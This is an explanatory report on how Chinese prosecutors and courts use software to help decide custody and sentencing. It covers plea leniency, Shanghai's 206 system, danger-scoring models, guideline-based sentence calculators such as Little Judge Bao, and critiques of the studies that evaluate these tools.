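# AI risk assessment and sentencing tools in China's courts

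## How are sentences decided in China, and how did software enter the process?

Courts and prosecutors in China use several kinds of software to help decide what happens to people accused of crimes. One kind produces a social danger assessment, a score of the risk that a suspect will reoffend, flee or obstruct the case if not detained. A sentencing calculator recommends a sentence based on case facts that an official selects. Similar-case search retrieves past judgments that resemble the current case, and a deviation warning appears when a judge's draft sentence differs from the predicted one by more than a set threshold. More recently, some courts have added language models, which are AI systems trained on text and can summarise case files and draft legal reasoning. China Judgments Online, the public database of court decisions, is a main source of training data for court software. The Supreme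 People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, maintains the database and issues guidance and policy to all lower courts.

China officially calls its programme to digitise and automate the work of the courts the "smart court". Officials present the software as an assistant that leaves the decision to the judge, and the same description recurs across the tools surveyed in *China*, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's overview of AI in the country's criminal justice system. How meaningful that assurance is depends partly on who determines the sentence, and in most Chinese criminal cases a prosecutor is the first to propose a specific one.

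### Police, procuratorate, court and defence

The police investigate most crimes, and separate supervisory bodies investigate officials suspected of corruption. The file then goes to the procuratorate, the Chinese prosecution service. It has wider powers than prosecutors in many countries because it also approves arrests and supervises the legality of proceedings. Here, an arrest is a formal decision to keep a suspect in custody. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) lists the three conditions for arrest: evidence of a crime, a likely sentence of imprisonment or worse, and a social danger that bail could not prevent. Guo and Yang regard the third as the most subjective, and some procuratorates and courts have begun using scoring software to assess it.

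*最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), the Supreme People's Procuratorate's annual report to the legislature, says prosecutors approved the arrest of 664,000 people in 2025 and prosecuted 1.404 million, down 11.7% and 13.9% from the year before. Minor offences accounted for 85.2% of the people whose cases prosecutors concluded that year, as 单 (2026) reported from the press conference on the procuratorate's annual white papers. This many routine cases create a natural market for software that proposes standard answers.

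The Criminal Procedure Law sets the rules for handling criminal cases. The legislature adopted it in 1979 and has amended it three times, most recently in 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*. The current text comes from the NPC Standing Committee's *Decision ... on Revising the Criminal Procedure Law* (2018). It gives prosecutors one month to decide whether to charge a suspect, with 15 more days for a major or complex case. They must check that the facts are clear, the evidence is sufficient and the investigation was lawful. They may send the case back for more investigation at most twice, and may drop a minor case that needs no punishment.

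At trial, a panel of three judges, or of three or seven judges and lay assessors, hears the case and decides by majority. In the lowest courts, a single judge may hear cases under summary or expedited procedures. In difficult or major cases, the panel can ask the court's president to refer the matter to the judicial committee, a body inside the court whose decision the panel must carry out.

The defence is the weakest of the four. A suspect may hire a lawyer or, without one, consult a duty lawyer, who is on call and does not take over the whole defence. In *新华视点丨禁止有罪推定、完善人身强制措施……刑事诉讼法拟作这些修改*, the Xinhua reporters 孙, 李 and 刘 (2026) quote Peng Xinlin, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, who says that suspects in some fairly serious cases have no defence counsel while prosecutors review the case. A proposed amendment would extend legal aid to that stage, which matters because the suspect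 and the prosecutor usually agree on the sentence then.

### Plea leniency and the prosecutor's number

They do so through plea leniency, the procedure in which a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment in return for a lighter sentence. After a pilot that began in 2016, the 2018 amendment made it part of the national law. Unlike an American plea bargain, it does not in general let the two sides negotiate over the charge: the suspect accepts a proposed sentence for the crime that the prosecutor believes he committed. The steps run as follows:

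1. The prosecutor tells the suspect his rights and hears the views of the defender or duty lawyer, and of the victim, on the facts, the charge, the proposed leniency and the trial procedure (Article 173).
2. The suspect signs a statement accepting the proposed sentence and procedure, with the defender or duty lawyer present (Article 174).
3. The prosecutor sends the court a sentencing recommendation, which is the sentence he formally proposes. It covers the main punishment, any additional ones such as a fine, and whether the defendant should get probation (Article 176).
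4. The presiding judge checks that the defendant entered the plea voluntarily and that the statement is genuine and lawful (Article 190).
5. The court gives judgment, and in doing so it "generally" follows the prosecutor on both crime and sentence (Article 201).

Under Article 201, the court need not follow the prosecutor in five situations: the conduct was not a crime or the defendant should not have been prosecuted, he pleaded guilty against his will, he denies the facts, the court finds a different crime from the one charged, or something else could impair a fair trial. A separate paragraph on sentence length says that the prosecutor may revise the recommendation if the court finds it "obviously inappropriate" or the defence objects to it. The court sets the sentence itself only if the prosecutor refuses to revise the recommendation or the revised one is still obviously inappropriate.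 This text gives a judge no clear ground for departing from a recommendation just because he would have given a few months less.

Nearly 87% of criminal cases in 2020 ended in leniency after a guilty plea, according to a government white paper summarised in Xinhua's *87 pct of criminal cases handled with leniency after guilty plea* (2021). In its March 2024 work report, the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2024) counted suspects instead of cases and said that over 90% had admitted guilt and accepted punishment at the prosecution stage. It added that parties accepted the first-instance verdict in 96.8% of plea leniency cases, 36 percentage points more than in other cases. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because people who have already agreed in writing to a sentence have little reason to appeal when they get it.

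Prosecutors quickly took on the new task of recommending sentences. In the first eleven months of 2021 they did so in 90.87% of cases, up from roughly 36% in the same months of 2019, and the courts adopted 96.85% of their recommendations, according to China Services Info's *China's procuratorates optimize sentencing suggestions for guilty pleas*. Guidance from 2019 had also told prosecutors that in plea cases they should generally name a definite sentence instead of a range. Officials with little practice in sentencing now had to recommend sentences every day that judges would accept. Guo and Yang say one use for AI in prosecutors' offices is to bring recommendations closer to the judge's eventual sentence.

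Many Chinese legal scholars take the adoption rate of almost 97% as a sign that prosecutors now dominate sentencing. The China Quarterly article *Plea Leniency and Prosecution Centredness in China's Criminal Process* argues that plea leniency has moved the centre of the criminal process to the prosecution, and criticises earlier commentators for suggesting this without evidence. The rate alone doesn't show who decides the sentence. Judges may be deferring to prosecutors, but prosecutors who want their recommendations accepted also have reason to recommend what they think the judge would have given anyway. Judges may also be influenced by anchoring, the tendency of a person's numerical judgment to stay close to a number seen first. In a plea case the judge always sees the prosecutor's number first, and that number may have started as a program's output.

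The legislature may soon loosen the rule. On 2 November 2026 its standing committee gave a first reading to a 55-article amendment. In *人大常委会丨我国拟修改刑事诉讼法推进刑事法治建设*, 孙 and 李 (2026) place the amendment under the constitutional principle that police, procuratorates and courts divide the work, cooperate and check one another. As 孙 and colleagues describe the draft, courts would generally adopt a recommendation only after finding the plea voluntary, the signed statement true and lawful, and the recommendation appropriate. The authorities would have to record the signing on audio and video, and duty lawyers would be expressly entitled to meet the suspect and read the file. Xiang Yan, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told the reporters that the change would return the final power over sentences to the court. On paper this is a real shift, because a recommendation now stands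 unless it is obviously wrong. But courts would still face the same caseload pressure, and the prosecutors' recommended sentence would still be in the file.

### Unequal sentences and the guidelines

Chinese judges had wide discretion long before plea leniency. The Criminal Law sets a minimum and a maximum punishment for each offence, and the range can be wide. Rape ordinarily carries three to ten years in prison, but with aggravating circumstances the range is ten years to the death penalty. Judges used to choose sentences within these ranges largely by habit and personal experience, and they seldom explained in writing how they had weighed the circumstances. People who had committed similar crimes could receive very different sentences from different courts, or from different judges in the same court, and it was hard to tell whether the difference was due to a relevant fact, a local custom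 or a bribe.

The disparity became harder to ignore from 2014, when the SPC began putting judgments online in large numbers, because lawyers and families could now compare sentences. The official response was the principle of "similar judgments for similar cases", or, more strictly, "same case, same sentence". Under this principle, defendants whose cases match in legally relevant ways should receive about the same punishment, whichever judge they get.

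The Supreme People's Court (SPC) issued sentencing guidelines, national rules that set starting points and percentage adjustments for common crimes. The 2013 version covered 15 offences. A confession, for instance, could shorten the term by up to 20%. In 2017 the court added eight more offences, along with rules on fines and probation. The SPC and the Supreme People's Procuratorate jointly issued the current version in July 2021. It added four mitigating circumstances, including plea leniency, so the discount for pleading is now part of the same scheme as those for confession or compensation. Provinces fill in the details with their own guidelines. The joint authorship fits the new division of labour, since prosecutors who have to propose sentences need the same rules as judges. Because the rules consist of starting points and percentages, programmers can write them into software.

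Some Chinese scholars reject the goal of treating like cases alike. No two cases are identical, they argue, so the slogan gives no standard for deciding which differences count; one critic called it a "false proposition". Punishment in Chinese law is also meant to educate and to prevent further crime, and equal treatment of equal acts may ignore what a particular offender needs. Critics often cite the case of Zhao Chunhua, who ran a stall where visitors shot at balloons with toy guns. The guns met the legal definition of firearms, and the court of first instance sentenced her to three and a half years for illegal possession. The court had applied the rule as written, but hardly anyone thought the sentence fair. The objection is strong against any scheme that counts only listed factors, whether a judge or a machine applies it, but weaker against the original complaint about differences that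 no one could justify.

### From Zichuan to the smart court

Chinese scholars proposed using computers to calculate sentences in the 1980s, and by 1993 developers had completed a first computer-assisted sentencing system, as Guo and Yang recount. The courts were then only starting to acquire computers; Nanjing's intermediate court tested an internal network in 1995. In 2006, seven years before the national guidelines of 2013, the Zichuan District People's Court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced sentencing software that it had developed with a technology company. District courts are at the bottom of the court hierarchy. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice dates China's use of AI in criminal justice from this program, though it calls the technology only "AI-like".

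Central policy followed a decade later. National guidelines on informatisation in 2016 called for "intelligent courts" that would digitise every phase of a case, from registration to enforcement. In 2017 the SPC issued opinions on accelerating the construction of smart courts, which called for big data and AI to relieve judges of non-judicial work. In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, included judicial AI in its national AI plan. The procuratorate issued an action guide for "smart prosecution" in 2018. That year the science ministry also gave three law schools a total of more than 140 million yuan to develop court technology with local courts and companies.

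Heavy workloads made courts receptive to software. A judicial reform had cut the number of judges by 43%, to about 120,000, and they faced more than 20 million cases of all kinds a year. Their superiors could also use a system that handles every file to see how each judge was performing. The Oxford overview lists better monitoring of judges as one aim of the smart court strategy.

Local courts then experimented with tools for the kinds of case they knew best, and other courts could copy a tool if it seemed to work. Beijing's high court built "Smart Judge", and Hainan's built a system for standardising sentences. Yunnan is on the drug routes from Southeast Asia, and its high court built a platform for analysing drug cases. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, linked investigation, prosecution and trial in one system, and Jiangsu's high court built a platform that includes deviation warnings. The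 SPC launched a national similar-case search in 2018. In 2022 it issued guidance that set targets of AI support in all courts by the end of 2025 and a fully working system by 2030.

### The 206 system

The best-known local project is Shanghai's 206 system, software that police, prosecutors and courts share for criminal cases. The Shanghai High People's Court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and language technology company. More than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build into the code.

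The project grew out of concern about wrongful convictions, and sentencing was not its main purpose at first. Official media traced these convictions to weak or illegal evidence, careless examination of evidence, and differences between the people handling cases. In response, the developers gave the software a list of the evidence needed for each type of offence, and it alerts the user if an item is missing or defective. Police, prosecutors and judges work from the same list, so gaps should be found during the investigation rather than at trial.

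Ma Changshan, a professor in Shanghai who studies the system, told Wang (2019), in *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice*, that the developers began with criminal cases because the legal rules there are more complete and clear. He also described how the software picks out the time, place, people, behaviour and consequences in a file and compares a suspect's successive confessions for contradictions. By the time of its full use in Shanghai the system had these functions:

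- guides to the evidence each offence requires and to the rules for collecting it
- outlines of questions for police interrogations
- review of single items of evidence, and of whether all of them together form a complete chain
- social danger assessments
- a reference sentence, with a list of similar past cases
- transfer of electronic files between the agencies
- help in the courtroom, such as transcription and the display of evidence on screens

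The version for prosecutors also contains thresholds for arrest and prosecution in 71 types of offence. A prosecutor who orders an arrest against the software's advice may have to justify the decision, so the software has more influence than the word "assistant" suggests. To create training data for sentencing, the developers extracted from past case documents the circumstances of each case, the statutory punishment, the benchmark and the sentence the court announced.

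The Shanghai No. 2 Intermediate People's Court first formally used the system in a courtroom in January 2019. According to Sixth Tone's *Shanghai Court Adopts New AI Assistant*, the system displayed material on screens in response to spoken commands and transcribed the hearing, identifying each speaker as judge, prosecutor or defendant. The court's president, Guo Weiqing, said that it could help judges ascertain facts and ensure that innocent people do not face investigation. In a press report from the same year, cited by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, a Shanghai police officer said that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence.

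The claim about omission is plausible, at least for items on the list, but the claim about fabrication is not. A program can detect that a confession lacks a signature or conflicts with an earlier one, but a false confession that is complete and consistent would pass, and an officer who knows what the software checks for can work out what the file has to contain. Most public accounts of the system's achievements come from the people who built it or from state media, and researchers have measured little of its effect.

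The system has still expanded. The first version was used for trials, the second for wider promotion, and the third went into full use across Shanghai. The software is now in its fourth version. Since December 2018, it has connected the agencies so that a criminal case can be handled online from filing to parole, and the developers have extended it to some civil and administrative cases. iFlytek has sold similar systems to judicial bodies in places including Anhui, Shanxi, Guizhou, Xinjiang, Henan, Qinghai and the city of Shenzhen. Its court business took in 459 million yuan in the first half of 2019. Coverage remains uneven, so a defendant may encounter software at every stage of a case in one province but very little in another.

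## Do Chinese courts score how dangerous a defendant is?

Researchers have documented social danger assessments mainly in the decision whether to hold a suspect in custody before trial. During the investigation, the procuratorate makes that decision, so the person reading the score is usually a prosecutor.

"Risk assessment" can refer to three different things in this setting, and Shanghai's 206 system calculates more than one of them.

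| What the software estimates | Where it appears | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The danger a person poses: reoffending, flight or obstruction of the case | Systems in Yuncheng and Nansha; the arrest function of the 206 system | Custody or bail |
| The sentence a court is likely to pass | Zichuan's sentencing software; the reference sentence in the 206 system | The prosecutor's recommendation and the judge's sentence |
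| A judge's departure from the norm | Deviation warnings, as on the Jiangsu high court's platform | Whether the judge reconsiders or explains a draft sentence |

A defendant's likely sentence, risk of flight and risk of reoffending do not always rise and fall together. A petty thief who has twice run from the police may face only a few months in prison and still be likely to disappear before trial. An official who took large bribes may face ten years and have no further chance to take any. A deviation warning concerns the judge's decision, so even a harmless defendant's case can trigger one. Similar-case search only ranks past judgments by resemblance, so it does not estimate the sentence or either risk.

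### The legal test for arrest

Of the three conditions for arrest, the scoring systems address only the last, a social danger that bail could not prevent. Guo and Yang list the five dangers that count under Article 81 of the Criminal Procedure Law:

1. The suspect may commit new crimes.
2. He poses a real danger to national security, public safety or social order.
3. He may destroy or falsify evidence, interfere with witnesses or collude with others.
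4. He may retaliate against a victim, informant or accuser.
5. He may kill himself or flee.

Gao Tong (2021) recounts in *逮捕社会危险性量化评估研究*, a study of scoring at the arrest stage, that under the 1979 law officials had to decide only whether arrest was necessary, and that the legislature added the five dangers in 2012. Under the 2018 amendment, officials must also consider the nature and circumstances of the crime and whether the suspect has accepted plea leniency.

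The law requires officials to arrest some suspects without assessing how dangerous they are. These are suspects likely to be sentenced to ten years or more, and suspects likely to go to prison who have committed an intentional crime before or whose identity is unknown. Zhou Xiang (2024), a legal scholar at Zhejiang University who once reviewed arrests, writes in *逮捕审查判断中犯罪嫌疑人社会危险性的量化评估* that he saw officials apply this rule without exception. A score can affect the decision to arrest only in the remaining cases.

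Under Article 37 of the constitution, the police can carry out an arrest only if a procuratorate approves or decides on it or a court decides on it. The procuratorate decides during the investigation and the court at trial, as Liu Jihua (2012) explains in *逮捕审查制度的中国模式及其改革*. Liu objects that the procuratorate is also the prosecuting party, and he wants courts to review arrests during the investigation too. Later reforms have made his objection stronger, because one department of the procuratorate now handles both the arrest and the charge.

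Prosecutors also have a personal reason to lean towards custody. Lu Zhengji (2025), in *The Pretrial Detention System under the Governance of Minor Offenses*, points to the procuratorate's own quality standards. Under these, a prosecutor makes an error if he approves an arrest without evidence of a crime, or if he refuses a necessary arrest and the suspect then offends again or seriously obstructs the case. The police have usually gathered a good deal of evidence before they ask for an arrest, so approving one is fairly safe, whereas the outcome of a release depends on what the suspect does afterwards. Lu hopes an objective score would take some of this responsibility off the prosecutor.

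The decision affects the plea too. Lu calculates that a suspect in a minor case who does not plead guilty can spend up to 412 days in custody by the end of the first trial, even without extra rounds of investigation. A suspect who pleads guilty may qualify for a fast track with at most 37 days in custody. A guilty plea also counts as a sign of low danger, so refusing to plead guilty makes arrest more likely.

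### What the scoring systems count

Prosecutors were scoring suspects before the term "smart courts" was in use. According to Gao, in 2005 the procuratorate of Minhang District in Shanghai developed an assessment of whether juvenile suspects could stay out of custody, and offices in Beijing and Taiyuan later built their own tools. The Supreme People's Procuratorate called for more in-depth pilots in September 2023. Zhou lists prosecutors in Beijing, Wuxi, Pingxiang and Leshan as having tested such tools.

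Guo and Yang describe three systems that work the same way. An official enters information about the case, the program assigns points and reports a risk level, and the official makes the decision.

The procuratorate of Yuncheng, a city in Shanxi province, assesses suspects on 60 variables covering the nature of the crime, the suspect's behaviour afterwards, and the suspect's physical and mental condition. The system sorts the variables into five risk levels, from low to high, each with its own score. Prosecutors use these scores to decide on custody. Guo and Yang do not give the scores or explain how the program combines them, so it is unclear whether several minor risk factors can outweigh one serious one.

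The danger score in the 206 system has 32 indicators and is used for the arrest decision. A court led its development, which may be why people assume that Chinese courts score defendants. According to Gao, the developers used data from 2012 to 2016 and deep learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. They advertised a base of 300,000 criminal cases, but the models for particular offences used far fewer, with 36,779 for theft and 591 for homicide. The data end two years before plea leniency became national law, so unless the developers have updated the model, it is based on cases in which pleading guilty counted for less than it does now.

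More is known about the system in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou. It has 43 indicators under three headings: personal danger, social harm and "litigation controllability", which concerns how easily the authorities can keep the suspect available for the case. Gao studied what is evidently the same system, a 43-indicator model at a Guangzhou district procuratorate. Its developers took 27 indicators from legal provisions and 16 from more than 3,000 cases. Experts then weighted each indicator, and the developers checked the model against cases.

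Many of the indicators fit the ordinary idea of danger, such as ignoring a summons, threatening a witness or destroying evidence. Others concern the suspect's age, education, occupation, home, and drug or gambling habits. The list also includes confession, a guilty plea, compensation and the victim's forgiveness. Two items describe the case more than the suspect: whether important evidence has yet to be secured, and whether he is likely to get more than three years in prison. A long sentence may give someone a reason to flee. But a likely prison term is already a condition for arrest, so including the predicted sentence in the measure of danger counts the gravity of the charge against him twice.

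Several inputs are legal judgments. An official who enters "voluntary surrender" or "excessive self-defence" has already decided a question that the defence might dispute, and another official could answer differently and get a different score. Gao recommends replacing such items with plainer facts, such as whether the suspect came to the police himself and whether he told the truth.

Gao explains how the experts set the weights but does not say what they are, and Guo and Yang give no weights for any of the three systems. Zhou wrote in 2024 that no study had yet tested the quality of the local tools or their effect on detention. Nansha did report that after it introduced the system, the number of cases in which prosecutors refused an arrest because the suspect posed no danger rose 17.24% from a year earlier. Gao thinks the score may have contributed to the increase.

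A 17% change in one district is weak evidence that its software had an effect, because national figures have swung by more than that. Prosecutors across China refused arrest for 22.4% of suspects in 2019 and 43.4% in 2022, according to an analysis in *People's Procuratorial Semimonthly* (2024), and the share of suspects in custody before indictment fell from 42.1% in 2020 to 26.6% in 2022. Policy could also move the numbers quickly in either direction. *羁押必要性判断中的“一贯表现”证据研究* (Qin Zongwen, 2023) reports that approved arrests fell 51.2% in the first half of 2022 and rose 41.6% in the first half of 2023.

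A lower detention rate would not prove that the score is accurate. To test its accuracy, researchers would need to know how many people with high scores went on to flee or offend, and Gao says this is very rarely checked in China. The test is difficult because detained suspects have little opportunity to do either, but the authorities could at least track whether the people they release do so.

### A study of 132,645 case documents

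Zhou tried to work around the missing data with machine learning. He collected 132,645 indictments and decisions not to prosecute for adult suspects in four districts from 2020 and 2021. He chose these over court judgments because judgments leave out the cases that prosecutors drop, so using them would make bail look rarer than it is.

The documents contain no danger scores, so Zhou had to construct one. He found 154 explanations, all from one province, in which prosecutors refused an arrest because the suspect posed no social danger, and he counted the reasons they gave. A reason that appeared more often received more weight. Confession appeared in 64% of the explanations and got a weight of 0.127. A guilty plea got 0.109, a clean record 0.101, compensation 0.091 and the victim's forgiveness 0.089. With all 30 factors, the formula runs:

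Y = 0.127X₁ + 0.109X₂ + 0.101X₃ + … + 0.002X₃₀

Each X is 0 if the favourable fact is present and 1 if it is absent. A suspect with every favourable fact except a confession and a plea scores 0.236. If he also has a criminal record and has paid no compensation, and the victim has not forgiven him, he scores 0.517. Zhou classed scores below 0.3 as low risk and above 0.7 as high.

Most suspects fell in the middle group, where the score gives an official little guidance. Zhou's ratios imply that this group included about 60% of theft cases, even though theft was among the offences for which the score separated suspects best. For dangerous driving, the figure was about 94%.

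He then tested whether officials consider danger when they decide on custody. He trained models to predict their decisions and graded them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the real detentions with fewer false alarms. Models given only the facts of the case had an F1 of 0.83. Adding the charge raised this to 0.85, and adding the danger score raised it to 0.88. Zhou infers that officials take danger into account, though not necessarily by a strict method. The improvement is small, and in two of the four districts the danger score added nothing to the facts and the charge.

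Zhou mainly found that officials weigh the offence and neglect personal factors. He divided the 30 factors into offence and personal groups and measured how much of the variation in the danger score each group could explain. The offence group explained 86% and the personal group 58%. In another test, on the text of the documents, the passage on the facts predicted the score better than the passage on the suspect, although neither did so well.

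His explanation is persuasive. Prosecutors have about a week to read the file, question the suspect and write up the decision, often while handling other cases. The police compiled the file to prove a crime, and it contains little information about how the suspect normally lives. For much the same reason, Qin wants officials to consider evidence of a suspect's usual conduct, and expects it to counter their tendency to assume the worst.

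The statistics are less persuasive. Zhou puts compensation and the victim's forgiveness in the offence group because they repair the harm, and those two factors explain 73% of the variation. The nine factors that describe the offence and the evidence explain only 13.5%, less than the suspect's background (21%) or his other conduct after the crime (39.8%). If compensation and forgiveness counted as personal factors, the finding would reverse. Zhou also cites the fact that all 30 factors together explain 100% of the variation as support for his formula. But the score is a weighted sum of those same factors, so the result could hardly have been different.

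In theft cases, the prosecutors most often cited a confession and a clean record, each in 66% of their explanations. In cases of intentional injury, they cited the victim's forgiveness in 86% of explanations and compensation in 72%. Forgiveness may help predict whether there will be further trouble between the two people, but it is very little help in predicting whether the suspect will run away. Officials seem to use "social danger" partly to assess whether the suspect has made amends.

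Zhou concludes that scoring could significantly reduce detention in "complex" cases, in which no single fact settles the question. He identified these cases in two ways. The first set was 53,801 cases in which a model that used the facts and the charge made the wrong prediction. Officials had detained about 81% of these suspects, while a model that also used the danger score predicted 45%. The second was 4,152 cases in which a model based on the facts was nearly undecided. In this set, the actual detention rate was 54% and the predicted rate was 40%.

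The larger set does not support this conclusion. The study has only two possible outcomes, custody or bail. If the original model was wrong about every case and officials detained 81% of the suspects, the model must have predicted custody for only about 19%. Adding the danger score therefore increased predicted custody, to 45%. The smaller set avoids this problem, but its lower predicted custody rate may mean only that the model imitated officials imperfectly. Neither comparison shows what prosecutors would do if they saw a score.

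The data also do not record whether people on bail fled, threatened witnesses or committed new crimes, so nobody can tell from them which detentions were unnecessary. Zhou acknowledges that 154 explanations from one province are too few to represent the country, and suggests that procuratorates repeat the work with their internal files. He would also gather more information through questionnaires, electronic bracelets and a phone app that tracks people on bail. This could improve the predictions, but it would also mean closer surveillance of people whom no court has convicted.

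### Sentencing, probation and early release

Guo and Yang, Gao and Zhou all discuss danger scores at the arrest stage, and none of them describes a Chinese court that consults one when it chooses a sentence or grants probation. A score could still affect the sentence indirectly if it leads to detention, because a suspect in custody has more reason to accept the prosecutor's offer than one at home. Lu adds that detention makes a later acquittal worse for the authorities, who may have to pay compensation and answer for the mistake.

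Guo and Yang say that the authorities do use AI in decisions about parole and commutation, which shortens the sentence of someone already in prison. They say the software assesses remorse and the risk of reoffending from a prisoner's progress in rehabilitation, fulfilment of obligations, mental health, criminal history and family background. They name no system and cite no source, so the claim is not established. They also describe a platform in Jiangxi province that holds information on 470,000 prisoners, former prisoners and people serving sentences in the community. Officials there use it to monitor how likely these people are to reoffend, but Guo and Yang do not connect it with any court decision.

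In the United States, by contrast, risk tools predict events that researchers can later check. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, uses nine indicators to estimate the chance of a new arrest, a missed court date or an arrest for violence. Gao notes that the leading tools tend to use facts that officials can collect without an interview. Researchers can compare the ratings with what defendants did after release, and in Gao's account about 40% of those rated high risk reoffended. The weights in Nansha came from experts and those in Zhou's formula came from prosecutors' stated reasons, so a high score in either mainly indicates that officials would consider the suspect dangerous. American judges have also used risk scores in sentencing. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a sentencing court's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, because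 the score was not the only basis for the sentence.

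## How does software turn case facts into a recommended sentence?

The simplest sentencing calculators do the calculations that the official guidelines prescribe. Other programs estimate a term from what judges decided in earlier cases. The two methods can produce quite different terms for the same defendant.

### The arithmetic of the guidelines

Within the statutory range for an offence, the judge works in three steps, which Roberts and Pei (2016), in *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China*, illustrate with robbery:

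1. The judge picks a starting point from the basic facts of the offence. Ordinary robbery carries three to ten years, and for someone with no earlier robbery conviction the starting point lies between three and six.
2. He adds time for facts that make the offence itself worse, such as a larger sum or more serious consequences. The result is the base sentence.
3. He raises or lowers the base sentence by percentages for other circumstances, considers the case as a whole and fixes the final term.

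Roberts and Pei describe the version that took effect in 2014. The 2021 version keeps the three steps, and so does a second set of guidelines from 2024, according to Wang Yijue's 2025 article on AI and the substantive law of sentencing (*论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*).

In the third step, a repeat offender's sentence goes up by 10 to 40%. Surrendering to the police can reduce a sentence by up to 40%, and confessing after arrest can reduce it by up to 20%. An offender aged 14 or 15 gets 30 to 60% less. Under the 2021 version, a defendant who accepts plea leniency and has also surrendered, compensated the victim or done something similar can get up to 60% off, or more if the crime is minor.

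Judges normally add percentages that point the same way and subtract those that point the other way:

Sentence = base sentence × (1 + increases − reductions)

A base sentence of 20 months rises by 10%, to 22 months, if the judge adds 20% for repeat offending and subtracts 10% for a confession. For a few circumstances, including youth and an uncompleted attempt, judges multiply the adjustments instead of adding them. Suppose a 15-year-old robber has a base sentence of 60 months and gets 40% off for his age and 20% off for confessing. Multiplying gives 60 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 28.8 months, whereas adding the discounts would give 24.

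China's sentencing guidelines specify both the relevant facts and the formula for turning them into a sentence. Few other countries leave a programmer so little to work out. *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构* (Peng Yali, 2021), a study of the Chinese guidelines in theft cases, explains that American sentencing grids and English guidelines set out which facts matter and the range of sentences that results. Roberts and Pei note that the English guidelines give a percentage for only one factor, the guilty plea, and leave the weight of the rest to the judge.

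The formula still has gaps. Peng gives the example of an ordinary theft of 8,000 yuan where theft becomes a crime at 3,000 yuan, the starting point is six months, and every further 10,000 yuan adds six months. Most courts treat the first 3,000 yuan and the remaining 5,000 separately:

6 + (8,000 − 3,000) ÷ 10,000 × 6 = 9 months

A judge could also take the whole sum as a share of the first 13,000 yuan, which corresponds to 12 months:

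8,000 ÷ 13,000 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Peng prefers the second method because each stolen yuan then counts equally. The guidelines do not specify which method to use, so a programmer has to choose, and in this case the choice changes the prison sentence by two months.

### Little Judge Bao

The best-documented example of this rule-based design is Little Judge Bao, a commercial program named after a medieval official famous for his fairness. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists it separately from a tool called Xiao Baogong, but they are almost certainly the same product, because "Little Judge Bao" is the English translation of that name. *小包公·法律 AI 平台* (2025), a guide from Sun Yat-sen University's library, uses the Chinese name for a service with similar-case search and charts of past judgments. Shi (2022), a legal scholar at Sichuan University, describes the same features under the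 English name.

A district procuratorate in Guangdong has used the program since 2022, and various courts use it too. Shi says that anyone, including defendants and victims, can consult it online. A suspect could check a prosecutor's offer before signing if he has internet access or a lawyer who does, but many suspects in custody will have neither.

The user first selects the place of trial and the offence, then the facts, such as the number of victims, how badly they were hurt and whether the crime was especially cruel. The user then goes through a list of aggravating and mitigating circumstances, including age, disability, surrender, confession, compensation, an agreement with the victim, attempt and repeat offending. Some items have sub-items, such as whether a guilty plea came during the investigation, at charging, at trial or on appeal. The program then displays a table of the kind Shi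 reproduces.

| Stage | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory range | 3 to 10 years (36 to 120 months) | The Criminal Law, given the offence and facts selected |
| Baseline | 66 to 69 months | The program; the user can adjust the degree of discretion |
| Increase | 1 month, for a large sum of money | A circumstance the user selected |
| Base range | 67 to 70 months | Baseline plus increase |
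| Reduction | 60%, where the guidelines allow 0 to 60% | The program; the user can change it |
| Recommended sentence | 27 to 28 months | Base range less the reduction |

The last line follows from two multiplications:

67 × (1 − 0.60) = 26.8 months

70 × (1 − 0.60) = 28 months

The recommendation of 27 to 28 months depends almost entirely on the 60% reduction. If the user changed it to 30%, the same facts would give about 47 to 49 months. With no reduction, they would give 67 to 70. The guidelines allow all of these results, which span more than three years, but the program shows only the most lenient one, as a range one month wide.

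The guidelines often let a judge choose a starting point from a range of several years, but Little Judge Bao's baseline range is only three months wide. Shi says that algorithms narrow the range, and that the developers built them from the national guidelines, local guidelines and data on past cases. The program therefore relies on past cases as well as rules, but the table it displays does not separate what the rules require from what the developers inferred from earlier sentences.

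The 27-month figure is also a problem because it is below the statutory minimum of 36 months. China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English text of the code, distinguishes circumstances that call for a "lighter" punishment, which must stay within the statutory range, from those that call for a "mitigated" one, which goes below it. In the example, any reduction of more than about 49% takes the whole recommendation below the minimum, so its legality depends on which kind of circumstance the user selected.

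Lawyers disagree about whether plea leniency can justify a sentence below the statutory minimum. Wang Yijue thinks it can. Wang Fang, Gan Die and Liu Nian (2022), in *认罪认罚量刑从宽实效研究*, ask the legislature to give it that effect, which implies that it does not have it yet. A program that simply subtracts percentages would have one answer to this question built in, and the user would not be told.

Adding up selected items can also count the same conduct twice. A defendant who pleads guilty has usually also confessed, and may have compensated the victim as part of the deal. Wang Yijue warns that giving a full discount for each of these would make the sentence too short, and wants software to deduct the overlap.

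The program suggests a fine where one applies and lets a judge tick a box for probation. According to 罗 (2021), probation under the 2021 guidelines depends on the circumstances of the crime, the defendant's remorse, the risk of reoffending and the effect on the defendant's community. These factors can't be derived from the number of months, so the judge has to decide on probation separately. For a defendant facing about two years, probation may matter more than whether the term is 27 or 28 months.

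### Predicting from past judgments

A program can work out from past judgments how much each fact has changed the sentence, instead of applying a percentage from the guidelines. In the simplest version, a judge in a drunk-driving case enters the blood alcohol level and the damage, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. The 206 system's sentencing function goes further and learns from the circumstances and sentences in past cases.

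The program first turns the written facts of a case into data. It records, for example, that the defendant stole 8,000 yuan, that he had served a prison term two years earlier and that he confessed. It then compares thousands of such records with the sentences the courts imposed and gives each fact a weight. To predict the term in a new case, it combines the weights of the facts present.

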